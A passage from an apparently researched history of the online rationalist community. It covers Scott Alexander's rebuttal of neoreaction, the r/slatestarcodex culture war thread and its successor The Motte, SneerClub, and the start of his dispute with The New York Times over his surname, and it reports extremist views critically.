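Yarvin had contrasted Hitler and Stalin, who needed propaganda and terror to stay in power, with Elizabeth I of England, whose right to rule came from who she was and who could lose it only by being killed. Reactionaries reasoned that a ruler that secure can ignore rivals and spend her time improving the country. Alexander replied that a ruler whose rivals have to kill her has more to fear than a politician who may lose an election and retire. Elizabeth's grandfather won the crown in a civil war. Her half-sister Mary took it from Lady Jane Grey, whom she later executed, and sent Elizabeth to the Tower after a failed revolt. Elizabeth's government banned newspapers and ran a secret police. Alexander added that only about thirty of 84 Roman emperors died of anything like natural causes.

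Anissimov's example of stability was Habsburg Austria, which he illustrated with a nostalgic passage by the writer Stefan Zweig. Alexander wrote that while people in Britain between 1800 and 1918 "were mostly sitting around drinking tea", Austria was conquered twice by Napoleon, had eleven simultaneous revolutions in 1848, replaced its constitution, merged with Hungary, fought in a world war and dissolved.

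He then gave three reasons to expect democracy to be calmer. An election is a clear, repeatable procedure, so two people seldom have a plausible claim to the same office. It gives discontented people an option that is more likely to work than raising an army. And a leader who has just won a vote probably has enough support to make a popular revolt pointless. He said that the American presidency, viewed as a dynasty, had gone through 43 successions without a violent dispute.

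That boast looks weaker since 6 January 2021, when a crowd broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming an election result, though the winner took office on schedule. Alexander also had to class the American Civil War as a regional secession, although the southern states began to leave in response to the election of 1860. His choice of Britain and the United States also favours his case, since many younger democracies have fallen to coups. His mechanism explains why elections can settle a struggle for power where the losers expect another chance, which is a more limited claim than the one he made.

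Reactionaries tended to answer such comparisons with their own term, "demotism", which Yarvin defined as rule in the name of the people. This definition put liberal democracies in the same category as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Anissimov maintained that kings had hardly ever murdered their own subjects on the scale of "demotist" leaders. Alexander compared this reasoning to inventing the word "eargreyish" for grey animals with large ears, then arguing that mice must be larger than grizzly bears because mice are eargreyish and so are elephants, which are enormous. He also denied that kings had been gentle, citing the Albigensian Crusade, which may have killed up to a million people when France had about twelve million. After objections, he withdrew one of his examples, a Chinese warlord whose credentials as a reactionary were doubtful.

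The most important example for Yarvin's corporate version of monarchy is the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled personally and ran for profit. Between two and fifteen million Congolese died. Alexander thought it was close to the ideal reactionary state, in which one owner with overwhelming force extracts as much money as possible from a territory. Yarvin's defenders could answer that Leopold had no shareholders to dismiss him and no competitors for his subjects. But the Congolese could not leave, and the profit motive did not make Leopold let them.

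### How reactionaries answered

Some reactionaries said Alexander had attacked a view they did not hold. The blogger Foseti, whom Isegoria quoted, denied ever having read a reactionary who thought everything was getting worse. Foseti argued instead that great improvements in technology were masking decline in nearly everything else. Nick Land, a British philosopher who had coined the name "Dark Enlightenment" for the movement, argued that progressives were spending the gains of capitalism on projects that would eventually destroy it.

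A commenter named T. Greer, who was open to reactionary ideas, asked how anyone could test the claim that technology had masked the decline. If it had, none of Alexander's charts counted as evidence, and Greer wanted to know what would. One reactionary answered that a theory of history need not be falsifiable to be useful. Another said that opponents could game any set of numbers, so readers had to rely on judgment. James James did better by naming a figure his opponents could check, the number of assaults, which he thought ought to show the hidden decline.

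In March 2014 Alexander added a note at the top of the FAQ saying that he still thought many of its conclusions were correct but no longer endorsed every statement. He considered the section on decline weaker than it should have been, and he accepted a complaint from many reactionaries that he had treated all of them as followers of Anissimov.

### TechCrunch, and the move to Slate Star Codex

By then the FAQ had found a wider audience. On 22 November 2013, a month after the FAQ came out, TechCrunch published *Geeks for Monarchy*, a long introduction to neoreaction by the journalist Klint Finley that mentioned neoreactionaries on LessWrong. Finley (2013) also pointed out that Anissimov had been media director of what became MIRI, which the investor Peter Thiel had backed, and that Thiel had funded a co-founder of Yarvin's software company. Finley added that he was "not actually suggesting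 that there's a conspiracy" and called neoreaction an extreme minority position that would probably never catch on.

TechCrunch readers got much of the case against neoreaction from Alexander. Finley quoted Alexander's passage on the stability of democracies, and Alexander wrote four of the ten items on a list of reading "against neoreaction". Finley thought the movement appealed to white male "geeks" because it told them they were natural rulers and also victims of a secret religious order, so that every critical article confirmed what they believed. He wanted neoreactionaries to change their minds rather than lose their jobs. In *Ready For Prime Time?*, one sympathizer agreed with a fellow blogger that Finley had taken too narrow a view of the movement.

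*Neoreactionary movement*, an article on RationalWiki, a site largely hostile to Yudkowsky, reports that he publicly disowned neoreaction and cited Alexander's FAQ. It adds that the neoreactionaries took offence and left LessWrong, many of them for the comments on Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. Some had already gone to More Right, and several LessWrong members had welcomed that move because they hoped it would draw arguments about race and pick-up artistry away from LessWrong. More Right was poorly suited to argument because its editors closed the comments except in a monthly open thread and asked critics to write in by email. One left-wing critic had a long reply in draft but found the "entry barrier" too high. Slate Star Codex had open threads, and Alexander had already written at length about neoreaction.

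In 2014 a LessWrong user who had discovered neoreaction through the site asked neoreactionaries there how they had come to their views. The thread, *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*, drew 621 comments. One of the most prominent warned of a "Circle of Life", and a reply identifies its author as Yvain, Alexander's username on LessWrong. In his account, somebody associates LessWrong with neoreactionaries, "even though there are like ten of them here total", and comes there to question them. The discussion attracts attention, so more people make the association and come with questions. Eventually everyone is certain that the site is full of neoreactionaries, and people who want to hurt it say so in large letters. He suggested holding such discussions in Slate Star Codex's open threads, since his own name was already too tarnished to save.

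The thread partly supported his view. One participant noticed that comments beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber those by neoreactionaries. Another had hardly heard of the movement outside LessWrong and thought the site gave a false impression that it mattered elsewhere. This user wanted members to dismiss neoreaction rather than debate it, as they would creationism.

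A third member replied that people could dismiss creationism quickly only because others had already refuted it at length, and that someone had to do the same for a new idea. Neoreactionaries also wrote in LessWrong's jargon, so outsiders would connect the two anyway, and this member preferred that they see LessWrong as a place where people discussed neoreaction and sometimes criticized it. The user who had started the thread asked whether a site that avoided subjects to protect its reputation would have a reputation worth protecting. None of these arguments answers Alexander's warning, because attention drives the loop, and a good rebuttal attracts as much as a bad one. But his solution only moved the discussion and the association to his own blog.

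### Breitbart's guide

In March 2016 the right-wing news site Breitbart published a guide to the alt-right, a loose far-right movement then gaining notice through its support for Donald Trump. Allum Bokhari and Milo Yiannopoulos, who wrote the guide, were friendlier to neoreaction than Finley and gave LessWrong a larger part in its history. They wrote that neoreactionaries had appeared by accident, "growing from debates on LessWrong.com". They said LessWrong had encouraged its members to think like machines and to put aside self-censorship and concern for other people's feelings, and that a group of heretics emerged as a result.

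The origin story cannot be right, because Yarvin's blog was two years older than LessWrong. When LessWrong members discussed the guide after Trump's victory that November, one conceded that the two readerships overlapped more than chance would predict, but thought this was because Yudkowsky and Yarvin had attracted the same type of "contrarian nerd". Another thought the guide had the philosophy backwards, because neoreactionaries trust traditions that have survived and distrust attempts to redesign society by reasoning. This is a fair description of Anissimov's monarchism but not of Yarvin's patchwork, which he designed from scratch.

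By then Facebook users had shared the guide more than 32,000 times, and members disagreed about what to do. One expected future historians of the alt-right to read it and wanted to correct the record. The member who had explained the overlap agreed but was too busy to write anything longer. A third thought nobody had a reason to care, because the connection gave neoreactionaries respectability and their opponents a single enemy. This member predicted, with some exaggeration, that Wikipedia would cite the guide as a reliable source and that every LessWrong member would end up unemployed.

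### *Neoreaction a Basilisk*

Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic who mostly wrote about television and comics, argued for a deeper connection in *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book about Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land that she funded on Kickstarter in the spring of 2016. The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the story became famous. In *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*, published on her website Eruditorum Press, Sandifer wrote that she was interested in recasting philosophy as horror but did not want to spend time with the neoreactionaries who fascinated Land, calling them "banal edgelords".

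When people accused her of smearing rationalists, she answered in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*. She stated without qualification that Yudkowsky was not a neoreactionary and had shown "active hostility" to its worst beliefs, and she apologized for anything she had written that suggested otherwise. She considered him a crackpot, but one of the book's good guys. She claimed that rationalists and neoreactionaries "intersect", and listed the people and places they shared. Her examples included Yarvin's comments on Overcoming Bias, More Right's name, Thiel's money, and a novella by Land in which a character called Alex Scott presents one of Alexander's theories. She also cited former members who remembered a "significant chunk" of LessWrong as openly neoreactionary and a larger part as willing to take the ideas seriously.

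Most of this evidence shows that these people read one another. Land could borrow from Alexander without Alexander's agreement, and sharing an investor is weak evidence that founders share a philosophy. The recollection about LessWrong is hard to reconcile with the reader surveys, unless a few very frequent posters left that impression. The RationalWiki article instead suggests that the ideas themselves are similar. It compares MIRI's hope for a single friendly AI that would govern human space for everyone's good to the neoreactionary wish for a single sovereign. Both put great trust in one unchecked power. But MIRI's researchers feared that someone would build a machine nobody could control and asked how to make it safe, while Yarvin chose absolute rule over systems that already had checks.

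Sandifer's most persistent critic was the blogger nydwracu, who moved in both circles and laughed when she called him a white nationalist. In the comments on her post, he argued that the book would spread a false story about Yudkowsky and neoreaction even if it had "nothing in it but pictures of Teletubbies." Sandifer had replied in advance that the book also discussed the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, and nobody would conclude that Land was black. That reply works for people who read the book, but far more people will only see its title. Nydwracu also mentioned that only about a third of rationalists had not blocked him, which suggests that the two circles were on worse terms than their connections imply.

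Yudkowsky asked people to stop talking about the book, which he would refer to only as "[CENSORED]", according to *Basilisk a Reaction*, Sandifer's round-up of responses on Eruditorum Press. The request gave Sandifer material for another post, and she enjoyed how it echoed his reaction to the original basilisk. His request follows the same reasoning as the Circle of Life.

### Did rebuttal help?

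In his ten-year retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked whether the rebuttal had been worth writing and tentatively concluded that it had not. Neoreaction's supporters decided that he must like it because he engaged with it at all, and they commented on his blog for years. Its enemies drew the same conclusion, harassed him and tried to get him cancelled, although he was "technically against it".

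Both groups had evidence beyond the rebuttal. Alexander had stated the reactionary case better than most reactionaries, praised Yarvin's learning and let Yarvin's followers comment, and a private email he wrote in 2014 gave critics further material when it became public in 2021. None of this amounts to support for monarchy, but critics still treat the engagement itself as a fault. In *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a blogger who draws on Sandifer accuses Alexander of helping to promote far-right ideas that are "transparently wrong, both factually and morally". The rationalists' wiki page *Criticisms of The Rationalist Movement* notes that Yudkowsky and Alexander both explicitly refuted neoreaction and that critics associate the community with it anyway.

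There is little sign that the FAQ converted reactionaries. One LessWrong commenter suspected that it had changed very few of their minds, and nobody seems to have counted. It was more useful to people who were undecided or curious. Yudkowsky could point to it when he disowned the movement, and Finley could send TechCrunch's readers to a detailed reply. Alexander's retrospective does not consider these uses and focuses on the trouble the essay caused him.

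He also thought events had made the rebuttal unnecessary. Neoreactionaries wanted competent elites to rule over a foolish public, but in 2016 the American right chose a populist who attacked elites. Young people looking for an edgier conservatism joined the alt-right. Putin's invasion of Ukraine and Xi Jinping's record in China weakened the argument that autocrats govern more competently, though Alexander admitted that a few bad years for dictators proved little. Better movements took over the ideas that had attracted decent people. Campaigners for new housing showed that voters would sometimes allow building, and supporters of charter cities, new cities with their own rules, kept some of the patchwork's competition while leaving a national government responsible for human rights. He believed that some readers had accepted neoreaction whole because they had first met these ideas there. If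 so, an essay that separated the good ideas from the bad could have helped them, but the FAQ concentrated on what reactionaries got wrong.

Alexander called neoreaction "stillborn", the work of "a few hundred very online people". Its founder, Yarvin, is still prominent. On 5 May 2025 he debated the political philosopher Danielle Allen at the Harvard Faculty Club. *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment* (Barba-Kay, 2025) describes the event as "a strangely one-sided non-affair". Alexander argued that Yarvin's continued prominence did not undermine his view, because Yarvin's newer work, which praises democracy because voters can install a strong leader like Franklin Roosevelt, no longer deserved the name of neoreaction. But he also wrote that Yarvin had, in some sense, "the same ideas as always" and had only changed how he presented them.

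## The culture war thread and The Motte, 2015–2026

One of Scott Alexander's readers created r/slatestarcodex, the subreddit that hosted the culture war thread, as a place to discuss his posts, and volunteers moderated it. Alexander was an honorary moderator who occasionally deleted spam but otherwise took no part in running it. He told the thread's history in *RIP Culture War Thread*, which he published on Slate Star Codex in February 2019, just after the thread closed.

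### One thread for every heated subject

Posts about Donald Trump, race and gender provoked the strongest emotions on the subreddit and began to crowd out everything else. The moderators restricted them to a single thread so that readers could avoid them. Most of the subreddit went back to medicine, cognitive science and other calmer topics, but the thread grew to thousands of comments a week. Some commenters had come from elsewhere on Reddit and had never heard of Alexander's blog. The thread's regulars developed their own norms.

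Alexander had not expected the growth and did not explain it, but there are some likely reasons. Everyone who wanted to argue about immigration was now in the same thread at the same time, so comments got quick replies. People who disliked politics had less reason to complain because they no longer saw it. There were also fewer other places to argue. According to Alexander, CNN, NPR, The Atlantic and almost every other major news outlet had closed their comments in the previous five years. One participant thought that if the thread closed, the discussion would not move elsewhere and many people would lose the ability to have it at all.

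At its best, the thread was learned and odd. Participants debated the socialist case for and against open borders, and compared the medieval Rule of St. Benedict with modern codes of conduct. A moderator, baj2235, regularly collected the best comments. Another user, TracingWoodgrains, called the thread one of the few political forums he could stand to read.

The moderators removed spam, slurs, abuse and low-effort trolling, and asked people to try to understand and persuade their opponents rather than shame them. The thread's successor still opens with a similar notice. *Culture War Roundup for the week of November 10, 2025* (2025) warns that culture war arguments produce "a lot of heat and little light" and rarely change entrenched minds, but says that engaging with people who disagree is worth the time.

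These rules also discouraged people from bringing up some participants' past statements. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the closure in a 2019 blog post, *De-sneering my life*, and several former participants replied in the comments. One remembered that calling out a white nationalist could lead to a ban, and that people thought it poor form to mention that someone had earlier argued for outlawing interracial marriage. A moderator applying the norm of judging arguments without regard to the speaker would reach the same result. But a newcomer could then debate crime statistics with a polite stranger without learning what policies the stranger favored.

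### What the survey counted

By 2019 many people believed that the thread was heavily right-wing. Alexander disagreed, citing his latest reader survey, in which 51% of the thread's participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by a little under two to one. He thought this roughly matched the country, because Gallup had recently found that 34% of Americans called themselves Democrats and 25% Republicans.

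The finer political categories were less representative of the country. Few participants called themselves conservatives. People on the right were more likely to choose "libertarian" or "neoreactionary", and the left was divided among liberals, social democrats and left-libertarians. The survey option "neoreactionary" was for people who wanted their country to be more like Singapore, with prosperity, technology and stability ahead of the democratic process, so someone could choose it without having read Yarvin. Only about 14% of participants were even somewhat favourable to Trump, compared with the 40% of Americans who approved of him.

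The survey counted rare and constant commenters equally, so an even split among participants does not show that the comments were evenly split. In 2017, the most frequent commenters on Alexander's blog were well to the right of readers who never commented. A former participant in Aaronson's comments cited a similar analysis from 2018, but conceded that it covered the blog and not the subreddit.

The survey may also have missed many of the newcomers. Alexander reported in *SSC Survey Results 2019* that 8,171 people took it, all volunteers who had come across a survey for readers of Slate Star Codex. Reddit users who joined the thread without having heard of the blog were unlikely to be among them.

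Alexander picked ten comments at random and judged four neutral, three left-wing and three conservative. A sample of ten can't settle much, because three out of ten is compatible with a true conservative share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. When somebody complained about bias against transgender people, he counted mentions of the word "transgender" in three weeks of threads and found five, none hostile. That seems implausibly few for threads that received thousands of comments a week, many about gender. Reddit loads only part of a long thread, so he may have searched a small fraction of the comments.

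He admitted that he rarely read the thread. He thought the people who complained to him were mostly liberals from the San Francisco Bay Area who had never before been in a space with many right-wing participants. That may explain some of the complaints, but it doesn't fit the people who replied to Aaronson, at least two of whom had argued in the thread for a long time before giving up on it.

One critic, who had spent more than two years in the thread, said that a random comment looked harmless because most comments "talk about nothing", and suggested sampling only comments that took a position on race or Trump. Votes mattered too, because they decide which comments Reddit users see first. The former participant linked to a well-received defence of white nationalism and to a comment urging violence against the left before the left could strike, but acknowledged that the examples were cherry-picked.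 Aaronson had read the threads for some hours and had also found appalling comments, but about half the time he also found someone calmly rebutting them. He wondered whether the critics, like him, had sought out whatever would upset them most and scrolled past the rest.

Measuring the politics of the comments, weighted by how many people saw each one, would have resolved this dispute, but nobody did it. Alexander's figures are good evidence against the claim that hardly anyone on the left took part, but weak evidence of what readers saw when they opened the page.

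### How an open forum selects its members

Alexander had described the thread's main weakness two years earlier in *Neutral vs Conservative* (2017), his reply to a Vox article that blamed Republicans for abandoning universities and newspapers to build institutions of their own. He wrote that Voat, the Reddit rival he had discussed in 2015, had rules similar to Reddit's before the crackdown but was nothing like the earlier Reddit. He concluded, more strongly than in 2015, that refuges like Voat end up with "three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches".

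The essay also described a feedback loop in which conservatives leave a left-leaning institution, it moves further left, and more of them leave. The places they go become more extreme, and the people who stayed take this as proof they were right to be unwelcoming. Alexander believed this had happened to Fox News and to breakaway groups in video games and science fiction. He expected it to happen elsewhere because the causes were "systemic rather than community-specific".

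Unlike Voat, the culture war thread had strict and active moderators, but they couldn't control who was looking for somewhere to talk. A member of The Motte later compared the problem to admissions at an obscure university, which has to choose among the students Harvard turned down. Supporters of social-justice politics can speak on almost any large site, and most people stop looking once they find a place to talk. People banned from the large sites keep looking, and the polite ones end up at a small forum that accepts anyone polite.

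Departures can also change a forum quickly. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 2 of a forum's 100 users hold an extreme view and write ten comments a day each, while the other 98 write one each. Then half of the 98 get tired of the arguments and leave.

| Illustration | At first | After half of the others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme users | 2 of 100 (2%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Their comments per day | 20 of 118 (17%) | 20 of 69 (29%) |

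In general, if a share p of users post k times as often as the rest, and a fraction q of the rest leave, the frequent posters write this share of the comments:

kp / (kp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

Here p is 0.02, k is 10, and q rises from 0 to 0.5. No one has changed their views, and the two extreme users write no more than before. They would still be a tiny minority in a survey of users, but they now write more than a quarter of the comments a visitor sees. The 49 remaining moderates have as many extreme comments to answer as the original 98 did, which gives them another reason to leave.

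In practice, right-wing users leave too, and moderators can undo much of the effect in an afternoon by banning a few prolific extremists. But Aaronson's commenter remembered something similar to the illustration, in which liberals with better things to do dropped out, those who stayed were more outnumbered, and their opponents had "infinite time". The commenter had believed in calm debate but concluded that people who debate white nationalists while outnumbered will lose, whatever the merits of their arguments.

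Another reader of Aaronson's blog had enjoyed watching people debate objectionable ideas on their merits, but came to doubt that debate was the right response to white nationalists. The reader now thought the disagreement with them was about values rather than genetics. Better data on intelligence won't settle a disagreement with someone who cares more about social stability than about equality and human dignity. The reader was partly right. Hereditarianism is an empirical claim, and evidence can count against it, but no result about test scores would show that a country ought to expel or exclude anyone. A forum that treats the political programme as another hypothesis lets its supporters argue for it by trying to win a factual debate, even though winning that debate wouldn't justify the programme.

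### Why the thread closed

According to Alexander, critics first said that homophobic, transphobic and alt-right neo-Nazis dominated the thread, then that they dominated the subreddit, then the whole community around his blog, and finally that he was one himself. He described himself as a pro-gay Jew who had dated trans people, almost always voted for Democrats and lost distant relatives in the Holocaust.

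He acknowledged that people with such views took part. In his survey, 13% of the thread's participants were against homosexuality, 9% opposed using trans people's preferred pronouns, 7% identified as alt-right, and one person identified as a neo-Nazi. Some participants supported the fight against racial discrimination but thought races might differ genetically. He defended their right to speak and said he sometimes sympathized with some of their points.

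People harassed him even when he wrote about unrelated subjects. He once wrote a light post about mathematics and eating corn, which was popular on a mathematics subreddit until someone said it came from a site friendly to neo-Nazis. Readers then argued about whether anyone should link to him at all. People posted his real name, told his friends to drop him and offered money for damaging information. Someone called the clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired.

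He kept his job and his friends, but he had a nervous breakdown and shut himself in his room for a couple of weeks. He wrote that the experience had left him bitter, paranoid, and quick to see critics as enemies. He also wrote that the thread wasn't the only cause, and that some of the hostility came from his own "bad opinions" and bad judgment. As he became more careful in his writing, more of the threats involved the thread.

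Around October 2018, Alexander asked some of the moderators about moving the thread to a forum with no connection to his name. Friends, including Aaronson, had urged him to do it. He had also come to think that his blog could contribute to work on AI, effective charity and the reform of science, and that a harassment campaign would make this harder. One moderator, a college teacher who had nothing to do with the thread, feared for his job as long as the subreddit was associated with it. The people who ran the thread objected that most of it was inoffensive and that nobody should give in to terrorists. The nine leading moderators and other stakeholders voted 5 to 4 to part with the thread, then spent three months working out the details.

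Alexander argued that hosts of political discussions can easily delete spam and slurs, but are then left with people who politely defend terrible things. His main example was a man who turns up in every discussion of sexual minorities with a long, courteous manifesto for paedophilia. Moderators who apply a fair rule of conduct have no excuse to remove him. If such material is 1% of the comments, he argued, the host's enemies will make it 100% of what outsiders hear about. If the moderators ban it, the same enemies will turn to the next most offensive opinion, until only praise for the authorities is left.

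Alexander's own experience supports the claim about reputation. The prediction of endless censorship is less convincing, because hosts can ban a short list of opinions and stop there, and r/slatestarcodex still had plenty to discuss after it gave up culture-war topics entirely. But a host that bans even one opinion can no longer claim to judge only conduct. Alexander seems to have found it easier to give up the thread than to decide which of its opinions to exclude.

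### SneerClub

Alexander said one sign of the campaign against him was a subreddit for mocking him and the thread's participants. It had more than 2,000 readers, and someone there declared victory in a post when the thread closed. He didn't name it, but the description fits r/SneerClub, which Aaronson wrote about by name. Aaronson accused its members of using the thread's worst comments, most of which Alexander had not seen, to smear him. Neither man accused them of calling the clinic. Aaronson also admitted that he had spent hours every week reading the forum until about a month before he wrote his post.

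SneerClub predated the dispute. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* dates it to 2016, though SneerClub's own sidebar gave 2015, and traces its founders to r/badphilosophy, a subreddit for ridiculing amateur philosophy. The name comes from a comment by Yudkowsky, which members put in the sidebar. He wrote that "Sneer Clubs" form when people enjoy picking on a target together, and that they attract bullies.

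Their complaints weren't all political. In one thread in the *r/SneerClub archives*, a former psychology student objected that Yudkowsky took ideas from cognitive psychology, simplified them badly and gave them new names as if he had discovered them. Another member shared the rationalists' goals but thought Slate Star Codex failed at them because its essays tended to call something obviously true and then reason carefully from it to a reactionary conclusion. This member thought the reasoning held up, but the premise might be false or too simple to be useful. The member had first noticed this when the premise was that some races are smarter than others.

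This criticism applies well to steelmanning, in which a critic works on the argument and may leave its starting point unexamined. Other members exaggerated. One said that the ideological range of rationalist discussions "mostly ranges from Nazi to Nazi-curious", which contradicts a survey in which half of the thread's participants were on the left. In a later SneerClub thread, another called r/TheMotte a "neonazi training center" in a joking list of blogs and gave no evidence.

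SneerClub's membership was also self-selected. A Marxist there thought Marxists were overrepresented because rationalists were more hostile to Marxism than to other ideologies, which gave Marxists more grievances to air. Another member expected any forum for mocking people to attract habitually hostile people, even if its targets deserved the mockery.

By 2019, many of SneerClub's newcomers had left the Slate Star Codex community. One former participant in the thread disliked SneerClub's unfairness but had gone there because people there would call a white nationalist a white nationalist. Another said that many of the newcomers still looked up to Alexander and only wanted him to admit how bad the thread had become. A third distinguished them from SneerClub's moderators and longtime members, whom the commenter called trolls. Aaronson compared joining SneerClub out of respect for Alexander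 to joining the Taliban out of love for America, and asked why they did not simply write to Alexander.

Their strongest argument was that people should hold a community to a higher standard than a platform. A reader who had joined SneerClub made this argument in reply to Aaronson, who had pointed out that nobody accuses YouTube's executives of agreeing with every racist comment they fail to delete. The distinction is useful because members of a community, unlike YouTube users, choose one another's company and share a reputation. By that standard r/slatestarcodex was a community, and it carried the name of Alexander's blog, even though he neither owned nor ran the subreddit.

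SneerClub was also hostile to AI safety. In the later thread, a visitor considering a career in AI safety research asked why members thought that evaluating existential risks was charlatanry. One replied that the probabilities were invented and that the money would do more good elsewhere. The visitor admitted to "a bit of a panic" and began to consider using the same skills in global health or animal welfare. The argument that prompted these doubts was about AI and did not involve race or neoreaction.

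### The Motte and its offshoots

Moderators who had wanted to keep the thread, led by ZorbaTHut, cjet79 and baj2235, opened r/TheMotte in February 2019. After a week its top post had 4,243 comments. Alexander advertised the new forum as a parting insult to the people who had driven the thread off his subreddit, and hoped the attention would make it grow. One of Aaronson's commenters thought this was unwise because Alexander was enlarging the community while giving up any influence over it.

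The Motte's name comes from a type of medieval castle in which a stone keep on a mound, the motte, overlooked a more desirable but exposed courtyard, the bailey. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel used the castle as a metaphor for a trick in argument, in which somebody makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the challenger has gone. r/TheMotte told its members to make only claims they could defend.

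r/TheMotte kept the weekly thread and required anyone who posted a link there to add commentary. Under the later site's rules, members are to state their objections openly and to write as if everyone is reading and they want everyone "to be included in the discussion". If moderators enforced the last rule strictly, anyone writing about the intelligence of black people would have to write for black readers too, which is more than Alexander's comment policy required. The moderators of r/TheMotte also said that user sentiment largely drove their decisions, so the kinds of comments that users reported could change as the membership changed.

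Members have disagreed about whether the rules ensure charity or only good manners. One complained that people could be as uncharitable as they liked if they buried it in 500 words and avoided slurs. Another answered that rules could only govern tone, because moderators can't see what anyone feels. A third thought that charity should eventually run out, and said the forum had given a fair hearing to the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election, the stronger versions of which had mostly failed.

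Two subreddits, r/CultureWarRoundup and r/theschism, split off while the forum was still on Reddit. One longtime member recalled that r/CultureWarRoundup favoured views further to the right, but that the split was mainly over how people should engage with one another. The member described r/theschism as an openly political break that followed disputes about Kyle Rittenhouse, and called it a naive experiment. Rittenhouse shot three men, two of them fatally, during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in August 2020, and a jury later acquitted him. When people who dislike a forum's drift to the right leave to start another, their departure can reinforce the drift because fewer members remain to object.

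### Leaving Reddit

The Motte's moderators had reason to worry about Reddit. In 2020 the company banned r/The_Donald, a large forum for Trump's supporters that it had quarantined a year earlier, and about 2,000 other communities. InsideHook reported that the bans also included a left-wing podcast's subreddit with 160,000 members.

ZorbaTHut announced in 2022 that The Motte was leaving Reddit. Joseph Reagle quotes the announcement in *Community fission*, slides for a class on communities that left Reddit. ZorbaTHut wrote that Reddit had become hostile and had just removed a comment that discussed the meaning of different kinds of parentheses. He was presumably referring to the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names. With its own servers, he wrote, the forum would no longer be controlled by "anyone with less power than an actual government".

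The move to a new site risked leaving most members behind. In a welcome thread there, one member of The Motte argued that a move succeeds only if the moderators shut down or cripple the old subreddit. Otherwise, the member said, most people stay where they are, and the new site is left with "a dwindling group of ever witchier witches". Others wondered where new members would come from without Reddit. One member was glad of the distance from the rationalist and effective altruist movements, because those movements could now stay out of tribal politics and perhaps get something done.

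Other communities that left Reddit had mixed results. Reagle's slides describe r/GenderCritical, a feminist group that Reddit banned in 2020. A month later its moderators launched their own site, Ovarit, which had about 1,600 users after its first few weeks. Ovarit announced in April 2025 that it was closing. The slides also quote the researcher Savvas Zannettou on r/The_Donald, whose users "became more toxic and more radicalized" after they moved to a separate site. They were also more active there, and they kept getting more toxic.

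Quarantines, in which Reddit puts a warning in front of a subreddit and makes it harder to find, had a similar effect. *Reddit quarantined*, an article in Internet Policy Review, reports that the measure did not reduce hateful material inside the quarantined subreddits and that many users left for less regulated sites. People who stay on Reddit after a ban may become milder. After one set of bans, members of the banned forums used about 20% fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit and did not rebuild their forums there. A ban can therefore improve Reddit while making the smaller group that leaves it more extreme.

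These findings apply only partly to The Motte. Reddit had punished r/The_Donald and the quarantined forums, while The Motte left before Reddit could ban it and kept its moderators and rules. Its members were also less united, since they had come to argue with one another. Supporters of a single politician may well become angrier together, especially during the lockdowns, impeachment and lost election that coincided with r/The_Donald's move.

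Slurs and insults are also a poor measure of radicalism on The Motte, because moderators remove them and people who want to argue for an ethnostate learn to do it at length and without swearing. A study that counted toxic language might find little change even if the forum's members had moved far to the right.

### The Motte on its own site

A moderator of the new site acknowledged that the forum had "trended rightward over time" and gave two reasons: left-wing members had less need to leave Reddit to find a conversation, and even before the move they could choose between The Motte and most other places. The moderator denied any bias in enforcement, saying that warnings and bans seemed to fall on the left and the right in proportion to their numbers, and that each side noticed mainly the penalties it received. Nobody had counted the penalties, but even perfectly fair enforcement would not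 have stopped the drift, because moderators can only discipline people who take part.

Holocaust denial has been the hardest test of the rules. In one discussion on The Motte, a member described the forum as practically the only one of its kind that allowed people to question the Holocaust, and denied that the Nazis had murdered Jews in gas chambers. The evidence that they did is overwhelming. Another member accused him of a "Gish gallop", making so many detailed claims that opponents can't check them all. The first member replied that critics faulted him for giving both too little evidence and too much.

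The forum's rules had encouraged him to give a lot of evidence, since they require more of it for more inflammatory claims. This deters lazy provocation, but a fanatic who has spent years collecting citations can meet the requirement more easily than a casual reader can check his sources.

One opponent avoided the points the denier had prepared by following a random link from Wikipedia's page on extermination camps to the city of Łódź. More than 200,000 Jews had lived there before the Nazi invasion, and fewer than 10,000 survived the war. He asked which of these figures the denier disputed, and the denier attacked their sources. The opponent then asked how many the denier thought had survived, and whether he would bet that at least half of the Jews in a randomly chosen Polish ghetto had lived. It was a good rebuttal, but it took a volunteer a lot of work to defend one of the best-documented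 events in history, and the rules let the denier start again the following week.

Another member objected more to the repetition than to the Holocaust denial. He complained that specialists with a thousand hours of practice wore everyone else out, and that ordinary members left because they were sick of reading the same thing. He proposed a quota for posts about Jews and the Holocaust. He wrote that he didn't mind being surrounded by witches but did not want to read only "witchy ramblings". The denier and a third member answered that such posts did not dominate the weekly thread. The quota would have limited a subject without judging any opinion about it, much as r/slatestarcodex had done when it confined the culture war to one thread.

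The weekly thread was still running in November 2025. By then, some former participants had audiences of their own. In *With TracingWoodgrains*, alethios interviewed TracingWoodgrains, who had praised the original thread in 2019 and had since become a prominent writer. They met at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley, and discussed The Motte as "a training ground for future writers and leaders". When alethios posted the interview on The Motte, he noted that TracingWoodgrains was a contentious figure there.

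## The New York Times and the public record, 2020–2024

In early 2020, Scott Alexander learned that The New York Times wanted to write about him. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander recalled that the paper had pitched a story about how Slate Star Codex had warned about the coronavirus and recommended face masks unusually early. He never found out whether the pitch was sincere. The reporter, Cade Metz, had also discovered Alexander's surname, and the paper intended to print it.

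### The argument over a surname

Alexander had blogged under his first and middle names since college. He was a practising psychiatrist and thought that patients who could read his daily opinions would end up in too personal a relationship with him. He also worried about stalkers. During the trouble over the culture war thread, someone had already called his clinic to try to get him fired.

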